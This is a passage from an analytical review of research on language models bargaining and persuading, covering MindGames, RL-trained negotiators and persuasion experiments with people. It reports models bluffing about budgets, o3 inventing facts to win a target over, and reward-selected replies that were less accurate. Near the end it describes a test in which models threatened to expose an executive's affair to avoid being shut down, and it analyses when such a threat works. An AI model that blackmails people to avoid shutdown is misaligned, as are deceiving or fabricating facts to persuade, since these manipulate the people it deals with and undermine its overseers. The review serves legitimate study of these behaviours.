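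The researchers then varied how much time pressure each side was under and how good its alternatives were. A skilled negotiator asks for more when she is in a strong position, but the models mostly didn't adjust. When the prompts included details of the local market, GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 in four of the six scenarios and GPT-4o-mini at $225,000 in at least three. Buyers played by o4-mini paid a median of $235,000, the most they could, in the scenario that favoured them. Since each model played both sides, a general tendency to please can't explain why one model's prices favoured the seller and another's the buyer. These look like habits that don't respond to the situation.

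The models also rarely tried to understand the situation. Active listening and probing questions were the main strategy in 30% of the human negotiations and in fewer than 5% of the models'. Shah and colleagues suggest that heavy training after pretraining may explain why o4-mini tried to build rapport even when firmness would have served it better, but they didn't test this. They also claim that better models don't negotiate better, which is hard to establish with four small models.

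The models' difficulty in acting on what they know is more general than their agreeableness, because it also appears in tasks without a counterpart to accommodate. A model doesn't please anyone by pressing a familiar button, walking into a wall or calling Mary unreasonable. Some other effect of assistant training might contribute to the SimpleToM results. Gu and colleagues suggest, for instance, that safety training makes models more alert in stories about health products, where their predictions are unusually good, but that has little to do with giving way to a buyer.

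None of these studies compares the same model before and after assistant training, so it is uncertain how much accommodation contributes to the bargaining results. A useful experiment would repeat the car negotiation without the lines urging agreement and with clear permission to be stubborn, against a buyer whose behaviour stays the same. If informed sellers then profited from knowing the buyer's priorities, they had mainly lacked the willingness to bargain hard, and RL that rewards the seller's own score should produce the same gain quickly. If they conceded less but lost more deals, RL would have to teach them which concessions to trade and when.

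## Can a model persuade people without working out what they think?

The car sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' study knew what the buyer wanted and gained nothing from it. That failure matters less if persuasion seldom depends on such knowledge, and RL would then have much less to build. A canvasser can use the same argument at every door, and if it persuades most people, she doesn't need to know what any of them thinks.

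### A game that punishes saying too much

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) introduce MindGames, a game that a persuader can't win reliably without finding out what the other player thinks. It tests what they call planning theory of mind, the ability to use an understanding of someone's beliefs and wishes to plan how to change what that person does.

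The persuader wants a target to choose a particular one of three proposals, such as policies on AI. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things, such as safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The game below is one of the researchers' examples, with made-up values for the effects they don't state. The target likes safety, speed and trust equally, and the persuader wants it to choose proposal A.

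| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Target's score at the start | After two disclosures | Knowing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 (unknown) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | +1 (unknown) | +1 (unknown) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1 (unknown) | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target starts out preferring C. If the persuader discloses that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, the target switches to A. If she discloses only the first fact, A and C tie and the target stays with C. If she also mentions both of B's advantages, it chooses B. If the target disliked speed, her first disclosure would have counted against A.

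In the original version, the target is a simple bot. It answers honestly when the persuader asks what it knows or likes, but it volunteers nothing and is persuaded only by facts about the proposals. The persuader can see the bot's knowledge and values in one condition but has to ask about them in the other.

To estimate the chance level, the researchers imagined a persuader who discloses $n$ facts at random, possibly repeating herself. Two of the nine facts are needed and two others spoil the result, so she wins with probability

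$$P = \frac{7^n - 2\cdot 6^n + 5^n}{9^n}$$

The first term counts the sequences that avoid both spoiling facts, and the other two remove those that miss a needed fact. The probability peaks at 7.5%, when $n$ is 6. The researchers used a higher chance level, 10%, in the games against the bot.

### Models that argue before they ask

The 2025 study compared 124 people with o1-preview, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In 2026, Moore and colleagues tested the newer o3, first against the bot and then against people. The table shows the share of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal.

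| Persuader | Target | Games (shown / hidden) | Target's mind shown | Target's mind hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Bot | 199 / 202 | 22% | 29% |
| o1-preview | Bot | about 200 each | 78% | 10% to 20% |
| o3 | Bot | about 200 each | 65% | 6% |
| People | People playing a role | 62 / 44 | 35% | 34% |
| o3 | People playing a role | 35 / 43 | 66% | 51% |
| People | People with their own views | 48 / 57 | 54% | 37% |
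| o3 | People with their own views | 18 / 23 | 94% | 43% |

(The 2025 paper's figures for o1-preview in the hidden condition don't quite agree, hence the range. Its statistical test found no significant difference from 10%.)

Both models easily beat people when they were shown what the bot thought, which shows that they could work out which facts to disclose. When the bot's thoughts were hidden, neither model did significantly better than chance. In its first message, o1-preview disclosed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people, and it asked fewer questions. People's success rate rose from zero after one turn to 29% after eight, while the models did about as well after one turn as after eight.

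In one of the hidden games, o3 spent three messages praising a proposal because it would speed up progress and increase public trust. It didn't ask whether the bot liked those effects until the fourth message, and the bot disliked both. o3 then claimed that the proposal would affect safety far more than anything else, though nothing in the game supported this, and the bot ignored the claim.

The 2025 study also tested whether help improved the models' play, with 20 games per variation. A hint that the persuader might want to ask about preferences didn't improve o1-preview's success rate, but an example of a well-played game raised it to 60%. When the model had to choose on each turn between asking and disclosing, it won 80% of games, about as many as when it could see the bot's mental state. Evidently it could use the answers but wasn't in the habit of asking first. Older models without extended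 reasoning also asked more questions in these variations but won no more often, so they seem to have also lacked the ability to use the answers.

RL looks like it could close this gap quickly for a model like o1-preview. Even at o3's 6% success rate, about 39% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one win for GRPO to reinforce. Some of those wins would come from lucky disclosures, which would slow learning, but a persuader that asks first should win more often. Nobody has reported training a model on the game, so this is a prediction.

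Newer models may also need less help. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), GPT-5 completed about 80% of tasks that required planning actions to give other agents particular beliefs, more than human participants did. Those tasks exclude persuasion by conversation, so they don't show whether GPT-5 asks a reticent person the right questions.

### People are easier to persuade than the bot

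In the second experiment, Moore and colleagues replaced the bot with human targets, told each one what to like and dislike, and paid a bonus for choosing the best proposal by those values. In the third, targets kept their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. Against people, o3 did far better than chance even in the hidden condition, where it wasn't told what they thought. It also scored higher than human persuaders in both experiments, although the difference in the hidden condition could be due to chance.

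These samples are small, and the 94% is 17 games out of 18. The researchers collected 413 games in the second experiment and 422 in the third, but kept only 184 and 146. They discarded most of the others because the target's first choice didn't fit their assigned or estimated values. Including the discarded games makes o3's lead in the hidden condition of the third experiment statistically significant, though some targets in those games may have favoured its proposal from the start.

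o3 didn't win people over by learning to ask. In the hidden games it put an average of 0.4 questions to the role-players and 0.6 to people with their own views, compared with 4.7 to the bot. Human persuaders also asked much less than they had with the bot. To see what had changed, the researchers worked out what the bot would have chosen after each conversation. In the hidden role-play games, o3's messages would have persuaded it 2% of the time, but they persuaded people 51% of the time.

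Part of this difference comes from how the bot handles ties. In the example above, a persuader who says only that A is faster leaves A and C tied. The bot stays with C, but a person may see no harm in choosing what the other player wants. The role-players almost never made a worse choice than the bot would have, and 19% of the time they made a better one, judged by their assigned values, so o3 wasn't succeeding by tricking them into bad decisions. People also volunteered what they cared about, so the persuader didn't have to ask.

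Targets with their own views could also change what they valued, and o3 gave them many reasons to. It told one person that a proposal for ocean energy would use slow turbines whose frames act as artificial reefs, and that 2% of revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral. The game specified only whether each proposal would raise, lower or not affect energy production, marine life and the coastal economy, so o3 must have made up the details about turbines and revenue. The person chose o3's proposal.

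### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

The human persuaders in MindGames were ordinary online participants who earned a one-dollar bonus for each win. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models against much stronger human persuaders. In four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human.

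The first three experiments measured attitudes to British policies. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the change with that of a control group who chatted about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on listeners (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online participants | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
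| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

(The lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, and the others from a model that pools all three.)

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, each did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them came back and spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

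In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the model raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective is based on these figures, though the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

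Hackenburg and colleagues describe no extra training for persuasion. They used general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, and prompted them to supply information, a strategy that *The Levers of Political Persuasion* had found effective. So the starting model already has this skill, as the inheritance view predicts. The experiments can't show how much of it comes from pretraining, because developers had already trained these models as assistants, usually with a good deal of RL.

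### What moves the listener

Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's lead over the experts. The models wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the lead over the coached champions fell to zero, so a model with no special training still matched them.

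Under this restriction, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Accurate and inaccurate claims worked about equally well, and listeners could hardly tell them apart. There were only 13 groups, and they differed in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't prove that making more claims causes more persuasion. In MindGames, the number of facts a persuader disclosed didn't predict success with people, but there were only nine facts, which leaves little room for the number to matter.

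Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible reasons why more claims might help. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may make the case look strong. A persuader who makes more claims may also be more likely to include one that matters to the listener. Suppose each claim independently has a 5% chance of doing so. At least one of twelve claims then succeeds $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%, of the time, and at least one of 37 succeeds 85% of the time. If this is how it works, making many claims substitutes for theory of mind, because a model that can offer every argument doesn't need to learn which one matters to the listener.

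Patience explains less of the models' lead, since the restricted models lost it even though they kept people talking for as many turns as the unrestricted ones. Confident language doesn't explain the lead either, since the AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans did. Warmth may affect how people feel about a persuader more than what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on charitable giving in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and personality altered trust and empathy but didn't consistently change donations.

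Listening didn't give the human persuaders an advantage. They said they relied more on stories, the listener's values, or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. But they chose their own approach and reported it themselves, so this doesn't show that good listening is useless.

### Paid listeners with little at stake

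The researchers paid people about £12 an hour to hold these conversations, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Few people would read 300-word messages from a stranger for that long without payment. No one argued the other side during the conversations, and participants had little reason to resist, since the most they could lose was £1. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that experienced salespeople and negotiators might do better than the humans they tested, and that people trust friends and doctors more than strangers.

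When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Changing someone's mind lastingly may require repeated contact, and we can learn little from either set of studies about how a model would manage a relationship over months.

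### When it pays to know the person

A non-adaptive strategy works on most people unchanged, while an adaptive one depends on finding out something about this person. Non-adaptive persuaders can still answer questions and objections, as o3 did, because the listener supplies what they need to respond to. Let $u(s,x)$ be how well strategy $s$ works on person $x$. The most a persuader can gain by adapting is

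$$V = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_s u(s,x)\big] - \max_s \mathbb{E}_x\big[u(s,x)\big]$$

which is the average result of using the best strategy for each person, minus the result of the best single strategy for everyone. Moore and colleagues built their bot to make this difference large, by varying its values and what it knew. For opinions about policy among willing listeners, it may be quite small.

Studies of personalised messages give mixed results. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4, given personal information, had 81% higher odds of persuading people than a human without it. Because both the persuader and the information differed, that comparison doesn't show how much the information helped. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites a study of 77,000 people in which personalisation didn't help. These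 studies also usually give the persuader the information, so they don't test whether a model can obtain it.

Misjudging a person can be worse than not adapting the message to them. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised donation appeals beat generic ones in one of two experiments, but appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both. Suppose a generic message moves people 10 points, while a tailored one moves them 13 if the persuader has judged them correctly and 5 if she hasn't. Tailoring then works better on average only if she is right more than 62.5% of the time.

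Misjudging the official matters far more in bribery than in ordinary persuasion. If a bribe gains the supplier 100 when the official is corrupt and loses it 1,000 when he is honest, the agent should be at least 91% sure he is corrupt before offering one. It can make its case on price, reliability and local jobs to almost any official, but to decide whether to offer a bribe it has to judge whether this particular official is corrupt.

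## What does reinforcement learning add when models are trained to bargain and persuade?

The models that played informed car sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' experiment had never been rewarded for selling well. One way to find out what they lacked is to train such a model with rewards for its results and see what changes and how quickly. Several groups have done this, mostly with price negotiations, where a program can calculate the reward from the final price.

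### Thirty thousand rounds of haggling

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, to buy products from an untrained copy of itself. They took the products from Amazon listings, using 802 for training and 128 for testing. The buyer has a secret budget $B$, the seller has a secret cost $C$, and each can send at most six messages. If they agree on a price $P$, the buyer's reward is

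$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}$$

limited to the range from −1 to 1. When the budget exceeds the cost, $R$ is the share of the surplus that the buyer captures, so paying the seller's cost earns 1 and paying the whole budget earns 0. When the cost exceeds the budget, every possible deal earns a negative reward, because the software stops the seller from going below its cost. Walking away earns 0. An offer above the budget ends the episode with a reward of −1, as does a message in the wrong format.

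Each update used 64 products, with eight attempts at each, and GRPO compared the eight attempts at each product with one another. The run lasted 60 updates, or about 30,700 episodes. The table gives results on the test products.

| Buyer | Average reward | Negotiations ending in a deal | Share of surplus in those deals | Offered more than its budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before RL | 0.013 | 73% | 24% | 10.4% |
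| Qwen3-30B after RL | 0.766 | 92% | 84% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, no bargaining training | 0.112 | 79% | 17% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4, no bargaining training | 0.402 | 92% | 44% | 0.0% |

The improvement came in four phases. The buyer tended to open close to its budget at first, but over the first 12 updates it learned to open much lower, and its reward rose. It also stopped exceeding its budget within the first few updates. Between updates 12 and 20 it opened so low that sellers kept refusing, and the deal rate fell to its lowest point of the run. From update 20 to 30 it raised its opening offers slightly and the deal rate recovered. From update 30 to 60 it lowered them again but still closed about 90% of its deals, which Liu and colleagues attribute to increasingly sophisticated persuasion.

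The reward levelled off during the deadlock because bargaining harder raises the reward only if the buyer doesn't lose too many sales. When a deal is possible, the average reward is the chance of a deal multiplied by the buyer's share of the surplus. A buyer that gets half the surplus in 80% of its negotiations averages 0.40, the same as one that gets 80% of the surplus in half of them.

### A bottle of cologne

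One of the test products was a cologne listed at \$70. The buyer's budget was \$56 and the seller's cost was \$23.24. Before training, the buyer wrote in its private notes that it would start well below the list price, and then offered \$50. The seller asked for \$60. The buyer offered \$56, said this was its maximum, and got the cologne at that price, which earned it a reward of 0.

After training, the buyer opened at \$10 and said its budget was tight. The seller replied that it couldn't go below \$30. The buyer tried \$25, and the seller asked for \$35. The buyer then offered \$30 and claimed it could go no higher, although it had another \$26 to spend. The seller accepted, and the bluff earned the buyer a reward of $26/32.76$, about 0.79.

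The untrained buyer wrote down a sensible plan and didn't follow it, which looks like the knowing-doing gap. But this is one conversation, and Liu and colleagues didn't test what the starting model could state about bargaining, so their results don't show how much of the strategy it already knew. A model of this size could very likely explain why buyers open low.

The trained buyer also had some help from its instructions, which were to get the lowest price it could. They included a sample reply in which a buyer says he is tight on budget and offers \$10 for a \$15 apple. The trained buyer's first message about the cologne repeats that sample almost word for word, including the \$10.

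### Which parts did RL have to build?

The early fall in opening offers looks like elicitation. The buyer only has to change one number, and its instructions already show how. Its eight attempts at each product would include some lower openings, which RL could reinforce from the start. The new habit took about 6,100 episodes to form. Keeping to the budget is also a matter of reliability, since the model could already read the figure in its instructions.

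During the deadlock, the buyer bargained hard but couldn't judge how hard to push. Ryle's chess player has the same trouble when he remembers a maxim but applies it in the wrong place. To recover, the buyer had to learn from the results of its offers, which fits the construction view. It may still have learned little, since a buyer can find by trial and error roughly how low an opening offer this seller will tolerate, then use that figure every time, regardless of the seller's replies.

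The buyer's improvement over the last 30 updates is the best candidate for a skill that RL built. Those updates used half of all the episodes, which fits the construction view's prediction of quick gains followed by slow ones. A buyer that opens lower without losing deals must also be handling the rest of the conversation better.

The evidence that it does so by persuasion is weak, however. Liu and colleagues infer it from the stable deal rate, longer conversations and the cologne example. They report in the main text that conversations lengthened in this phase, but in an appendix that conversations in which a deal was possible stabilized at a shorter length. In the cologne example, the buyer sends three short messages and pays the price the seller named in its first reply.

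The low prices may be due mostly to the buyer's sequence of offers, from \$10 to \$25 to \$30. Researchers could test this by keeping the trained buyer's offers and replacing its messages with neutral wording. If prices stayed as low, RL would have taught the model when to concede without much changing its ability to persuade. Even that result would give the construction view some support, because timing concessions to the other side's last offer is part of live execution.

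### Sellers the buyer hadn't met

The trained buyer also did well against a stronger seller. With GPT-5.4 selling, it averaged 0.408, compared with 0.182 for GPT-5.4 as buyer and −0.274 for the starting model. Its lead over GPT-5.4 was proportionally about as large as it had been against the original seller, so training taught it more than how to exploit an untrained copy of itself.

But its deal rate fell from 92% to 75%, while GPT-5.4 as buyer still reached a deal 91% of the time. The willingness to bargain hard seems to have carried over better than the sense of how far to push. We would expect this if RL had brought out a general habit of opening low and then adjusted it to one particular seller.

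Liu and colleagues also gave the original seller difficult personalities. When the seller was told to plead desperately for more money, the trained buyer still scored an average of 0.695. When the seller was told to refuse almost every offer, the buyer's average fell to 0.117, but it closed 40% of the negotiations. GPT-5.4 closed 7% and scored about zero, and the starting model closed fewer than 1%, often offering more than its budget. A buyer that only opened low and waited would presumably have failed with this seller, so the result suggests some ability to respond. However, the stubborn seller was the same Qwen model that the buyer had practised against, with an extra paragraph of instructions.

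### Contracts with several terms

Haggling over one price can't show whether RL teaches a model to trade concessions, which the car sellers failed to do. Tabacof and Joglekar trained sellers to negotiate contracts with 7 to 10 terms, which allow such trades. The sellers were four sizes of Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google. They trained against two GPT models from OpenAI and were tested against GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not used in training.

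The table shows average scores over 1,152 test negotiations per seller, on a scale from −0.3 for no deal to 1 for the best contract. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights.

| Parameters | Before RL | After 104 steps | Gain | After 56 steps at triple the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.422 | 0.424 | +0.001 | 0.460 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.429 | 0.453 | +0.023 | 0.518 |
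| 12 billion | 0.525 | 0.588 | +0.063 | 0.601 |
| 31 billion | 0.542 | 0.620 | +0.078 | 0.623 |

At the original learning rate, larger models gained more. Tabacof and Joglekar suggest that RL shifts probability towards strategies the starting model already covers, and that larger models cover more of them. But tripling the learning rate gave the 4.5-billion-parameter model a gain of 0.089 in about half as many steps, and at the original rate the smallest model's behaviour had hardly changed. A small model that appears unable to learn bargaining may therefore just have been trained at too low a learning rate. The trend with size is also uncertain because they trained each version only once, and their two smaller models have a different architecture.

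These gains are far smaller than the jump from 0.013 to 0.766 in price haggling. The two scales measure different things, but the models also started at different levels. The untrained 12-billion-parameter seller already scored as well as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra in the same role. The Qwen buyer began by giving away most of the surplus, and it trained against a seller that behaved similarly. Much of its improvement probably came from correcting an unusually poor start.

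The larger Gemma sellers mostly learned to take more for themselves. At the original learning rate, the buyers lost 88% as much as the 12-billion-parameter seller gained and 93% as much as the 31-billion-parameter seller gained. At the tripled rate, the buyers' losses were only 55% and 48% of the sellers' gains, and the contracts became more valuable to the two sides combined, so RL may also have taught the sellers to find some trades that raise the combined value. These comparisons are exploratory, and Tabacof and Joglekar chose them after seeing the main results.

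The sellers' openings also changed. Before training, the 31-billion-parameter model named contract terms in its first message in 26% of negotiations. After training at the tripled rate, it did so in nearly all of them, usually proposing about six terms at once. The seller would have scored 0.757 if buyers had accepted those openings unchanged, and the final deals scored 0.135 less. This resembles the Qwen buyer's bold opening offers. Opening with terms can't fully explain the gains, though, because the 4.5-billion-parameter model gained the most at that rate and opened with terms in only 21% of negotiations. Tabacof and Joglekar didn't test a scripted seller that states a fixed offer and waits, which would have shown how much of the score requires any skill.

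In one run, the seller seems to have learned the habits of its practice partners. Tabacof and Joglekar trained the smallest model at ten times the original learning rate, and its average score rose by 0.050. It gained 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same family as the training buyers, but showed no detectable gain against Claude Sonnet 5. More than half its messages began with "I appreciate", and some contained unfilled blanks. In negotiations that ended without a deal, it typically repeated the same refusal to concede in all twelve of its turns. With only two test buyers, we can't tell whether the difference comes from the model family or from these particular models. Still, a detectable gain against only one of them fits the construction view's warning about simulated practice partners.

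### When RL undoes what imitation taught

Bergemann and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to imitate transcripts of two copies of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining over a single price. They then trained the models with RL, using GPT-4.1 as the counterpart.

Imitation taught the models to hold out for more, and the 8-billion-parameter buyer's share of the surplus against GPT-4.1 rose from 22% to 41%. But the 14-billion-parameter seller held out too much and closed only 49% of possible deals, down from 97%. RL reversed both changes, lowering the buyer's share to 20% and raising the seller's deal rate to 99%. On most measures, the finished models ended within about two percentage points of their results before imitation.

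Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward. Besides points for well-formed and consistent messages, it gave the model its share of the surplus if there was a deal and nothing if there wasn't. It also gave a losing deal the same reward as a sensible refusal. The 8-billion-parameter seller's behavior was consistent with this. In negotiations with GPT-4.1 where no price would have benefited both sides, it agreed to a loss 4% of the time before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4% again after RL.

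This explanation is probably incomplete. The Qwen buyer in Liu and colleagues' experiment also got nothing for walking away, yet it learned to bargain harder. Their reward penalized losing deals, but that doesn't explain why the buyer pushed harder when a good deal was available. Bergemann and colleagues also report that their 8-billion-parameter buyer closed about 70% of its deals with GPT-4.1 both before and after RL, so it gave up half its surplus without closing more deals. They describe their work as a pilot study.

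The imitation stage is more informative about knowledge and skill, because examples of bargaining gave the 8-billion-parameter buyer something that written advice had not. Every model in the study had instructions, written with expert advice, to open aggressively, make smaller and smaller concessions, and walk away when appropriate. With these instructions alone, the buyer captured only 22% of the surplus. Training on transcripts nearly doubled that share. Its share also rose against o3-mini, which it had not faced in training, from 11% to 36%.

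Stronger models benefited more from the same kind of advice. In a tournament of five general-purpose models, o3 as seller opened at about three times its cost and then conceded faster than any of the others. It captured 77% of the surplus and still closed 96% of possible deals. As far as is known, OpenAI hadn't trained it specifically to haggle. The Qwen buyer needed most of its 60 updates to learn the same combination of firmness and a high deal rate.

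### Choosing among a model's own replies

Training a model to persuade is harder because the reward is a change in someone's mind, which no formula can calculate from the transcript. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured this change in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain rated their agreement with political statements before and after an attempt to persuade them, mostly through conversations with a language model.

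The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that predicts how much a reply will persuade the listener. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies, and the reward model chose the one to send. The researchers did not use the reward model for RL, and the persuader's weights stayed the same throughout, so it could already have written every message it sent.

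Using a reward model to choose among replies added 2.3 points, on a scale from 0 to 100, to the open models' persuasive effect. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model went from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Frontier models gained only 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the frontier models' replies may vary too little to give the reward model much to choose from.

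The small model's result supports the inheritance view, since some of its own replies were as persuasive as those of a much larger system. But it could produce those replies one message at a time, which is different from producing them throughout a conversation. Conversations averaged seven turns. If the best reply at each turn is one of 12 equally likely ones, the model would pick all seven on its own in about one of every $12^7$, or 36 million, conversations.

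The judgement about which reply would work also came from outside the small model. A larger model that had learned from tens of thousands of real listeners chose among the replies the small model wrote. For the small model to persuade as well by itself, RL would have to build that judgement into its weights. Scoring every reply should make this much easier than rewarding only the final change of mind, for the credit-assignment reasons discussed earlier.

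Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but the gain was only 0.26 points, which could be chance. This may be because some of the listeners were easy to persuade, and a model that copies the transcripts learns from those conversations as well as from the ones with good persuaders. The reward model compares different replies to the same person, so differences between listeners affect its choice less.

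The chosen replies contained about one more factual claim per conversation, and the proportion of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. The reward model had learned to predict whether a reply would change someone's mind, which a false claim can also do.

### Why small models do better at haggling

In Liu and colleagues' study, a trained model with 30 billion parameters beat much larger ones at haggling. Results for small models trained to persuade are more mixed. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used RL to improve a model with 3 billion parameters, but it still did worse than larger models without that training. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) trained a model of the same size that outperformed GPT-4o at persuading other language models. A separate component estimated the listener's stance on likely objections, and RL trained the persuader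 to use this information.

One explanation is that haggling requires very little knowledge. The buyer needs to keep track of its budget and the last few offers, and beyond that its success depends largely on how firmly and how long it holds out. Larger models know far more, but that knowledge hardly affects the price they negotiate. They also tend to be accommodating, so a small model that has lost this tendency can outperform them.

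Arguing well about a topic such as energy policy requires facts about it. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models identical conversational training, each tenfold increase in pretraining compute added about 1.8 points of persuasion, and the larger models' claims were more accurate. Rewarding a small model for changing minds can teach it to use more of the facts it has, but teaches it new ones very slowly. It can also teach the model to make facts up. Larger models also probably start closer to their best at argument than at bargaining, because developers already train assistants to give clear and informative answers.

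The contracts with several terms seem to fall in between. The smallest Gemma seller scored 0.460 after training at the tripled rate, below the 0.525 that the 12-billion-parameter model scored with no bargaining training. A few hours of training in holding out probably helps less when the seller has to track ten terms and work out which ones matter to the buyer. The agent trying to win over an official also needs knowledge of the tender rules before firmness will help.

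### A negotiator that had read almost nothing

An older experiment used RL without broad pretraining. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained a small neural network from scratch on several thousand human negotiations over how to divide books, hats and balls. They then used RL to improve it by having it negotiate against a fixed copy of itself. The trained agent sometimes feigned interest in an item that was worth nothing to it so that it could later give the item up as if making a concession, although nobody had programmed it to do this.

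So RL can lead a model to a deceptive tactic without pretraining on internet text. But this tactic was easy to find. With only three kinds of item to bargain over, an agent will often ask for a worthless one by accident, and some of the people in the training dialogues may have used the tactic themselves. Broad pretraining matters more for tactics that an agent is unlikely to find by chance, such as bribery.

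### The missing controls

None of the bargaining studies by Liu, Tabacof, Bergemann and their colleagues shows conclusively whether RL brought out a strategy learned in pretraining or built a new skill, because each omits comparisons that would distinguish the two.

The test proposed earlier, which gives the starting model the strategy in its prompt, would probably be the most informative. Researchers could tell the untrained Qwen buyer to open at a fifth of the list price, never reveal its budget, concede in shrinking steps, and settle before its sixth message. A score close to 0.766 would suggest that training changed the model's disposition, while a deadlock like the one between updates 12 and 20 would suggest that training added skill. Bergemann and colleagues gave their models such advice but ran no version without it, so the size of its effect is unknown.

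Hackenburg and colleagues made this kind of comparison for persuasion. Models instructed to argue with facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models instructed simply to be as persuasive as possible. That 2.3-point difference is as large as the gain from choosing among a dozen replies in the open models, although the two averages cover different sets of models. At least in political conversation, a sentence or two of instruction can increase persuasion as much as a reward model trained on real listeners.

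Another useful control is to sample the starting model many times, as Yue and colleagues did in mathematics. If the starting buyer bought the cologne for around \$30 in several of 256 attempts, it could already get the trained buyer's price. The researchers would have to replay the successful offers against fresh copies of the seller to rule out luck. They could then compare pass@k for the starting and trained buyers at a range of target prices.

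All three bargaining studies also tested their models only against other language models. A human seller who gets an offer of \$10 for a \$70 bottle may take offence and refuse a later offer she would otherwise have accepted. Testing on people would cost far less than training on them. Suppose rewards varied by 0.4 from one human seller to the next, and the trained buyer's true lead over GPT-5.4 was 0.2. About 32 negotiations with each buyer would be enough to detect that lead, by the formula given earlier for telling an effect from chance.

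## Do models carry out coercion, bribery and institutional manipulation, and do they succeed?

The trained buyer that bluffed to get a \$30 bottle of cologne risked only losing the sale. A failed threat, bribe or price cartel can have far worse consequences, and developers train assistants to avoid all three strategies. When a model uses one of them in a test, that shows only that it tried. It may have carried the strategy out clumsily, and the target may have had no chance to refuse, report it or wait.

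### Blackmail in one message

In June 2025, Anthropic published tests in which a model handled email for a fictional company. The model read that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and leading models from other companies often did the same. These were general-purpose models that had not been trained to blackmail people.

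Attempting blackmail took little skill because the emails included the secret, the target, the deadline and a way to reach him. The model only had to connect two facts and write one message. That message counted as blackmail in the test whether or not it would have worked on a real executive.

He might well have resisted. Let $L$ be the harm that exposure would do him, $K$ the cost of giving in, and $q_r$ and $q_c$ the chances of exposure if he refuses and if he complies. He has a selfish reason to give in only if

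$$(q_r - q_c)\,L > K$$

If he refuses and shuts the model down at once, it may never carry out the threat, so $q_r$ might be only 0.5. If he complies, the model still knows his secret, so $q_c$ might be 0.3. The threat then has a fifth of the force that $L$ suggests. A skilled blackmailer has to convince a victim who is looking for a way out that refusal means exposure and that compliance ends the matter, but Anthropic's test didn't require the model to do this.

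Critics also dispute whether the attempts mean much, since every email in the scenario matters to the plot, the model has few other options, and it may notice that the situation is staged. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it decided the scenario was real and 6.5% of those where it decided it was a test. Suspicion does change the behaviour, as the critics say, but here it made the model less likely to blackmail. A rate of 96% in a staged case is still a poor guide to what matters for RL, which is how often a model would try blackmail in ordinary work, where nobody has laid out the secret and the deadline for it.

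### Invented quotes and broken cartels

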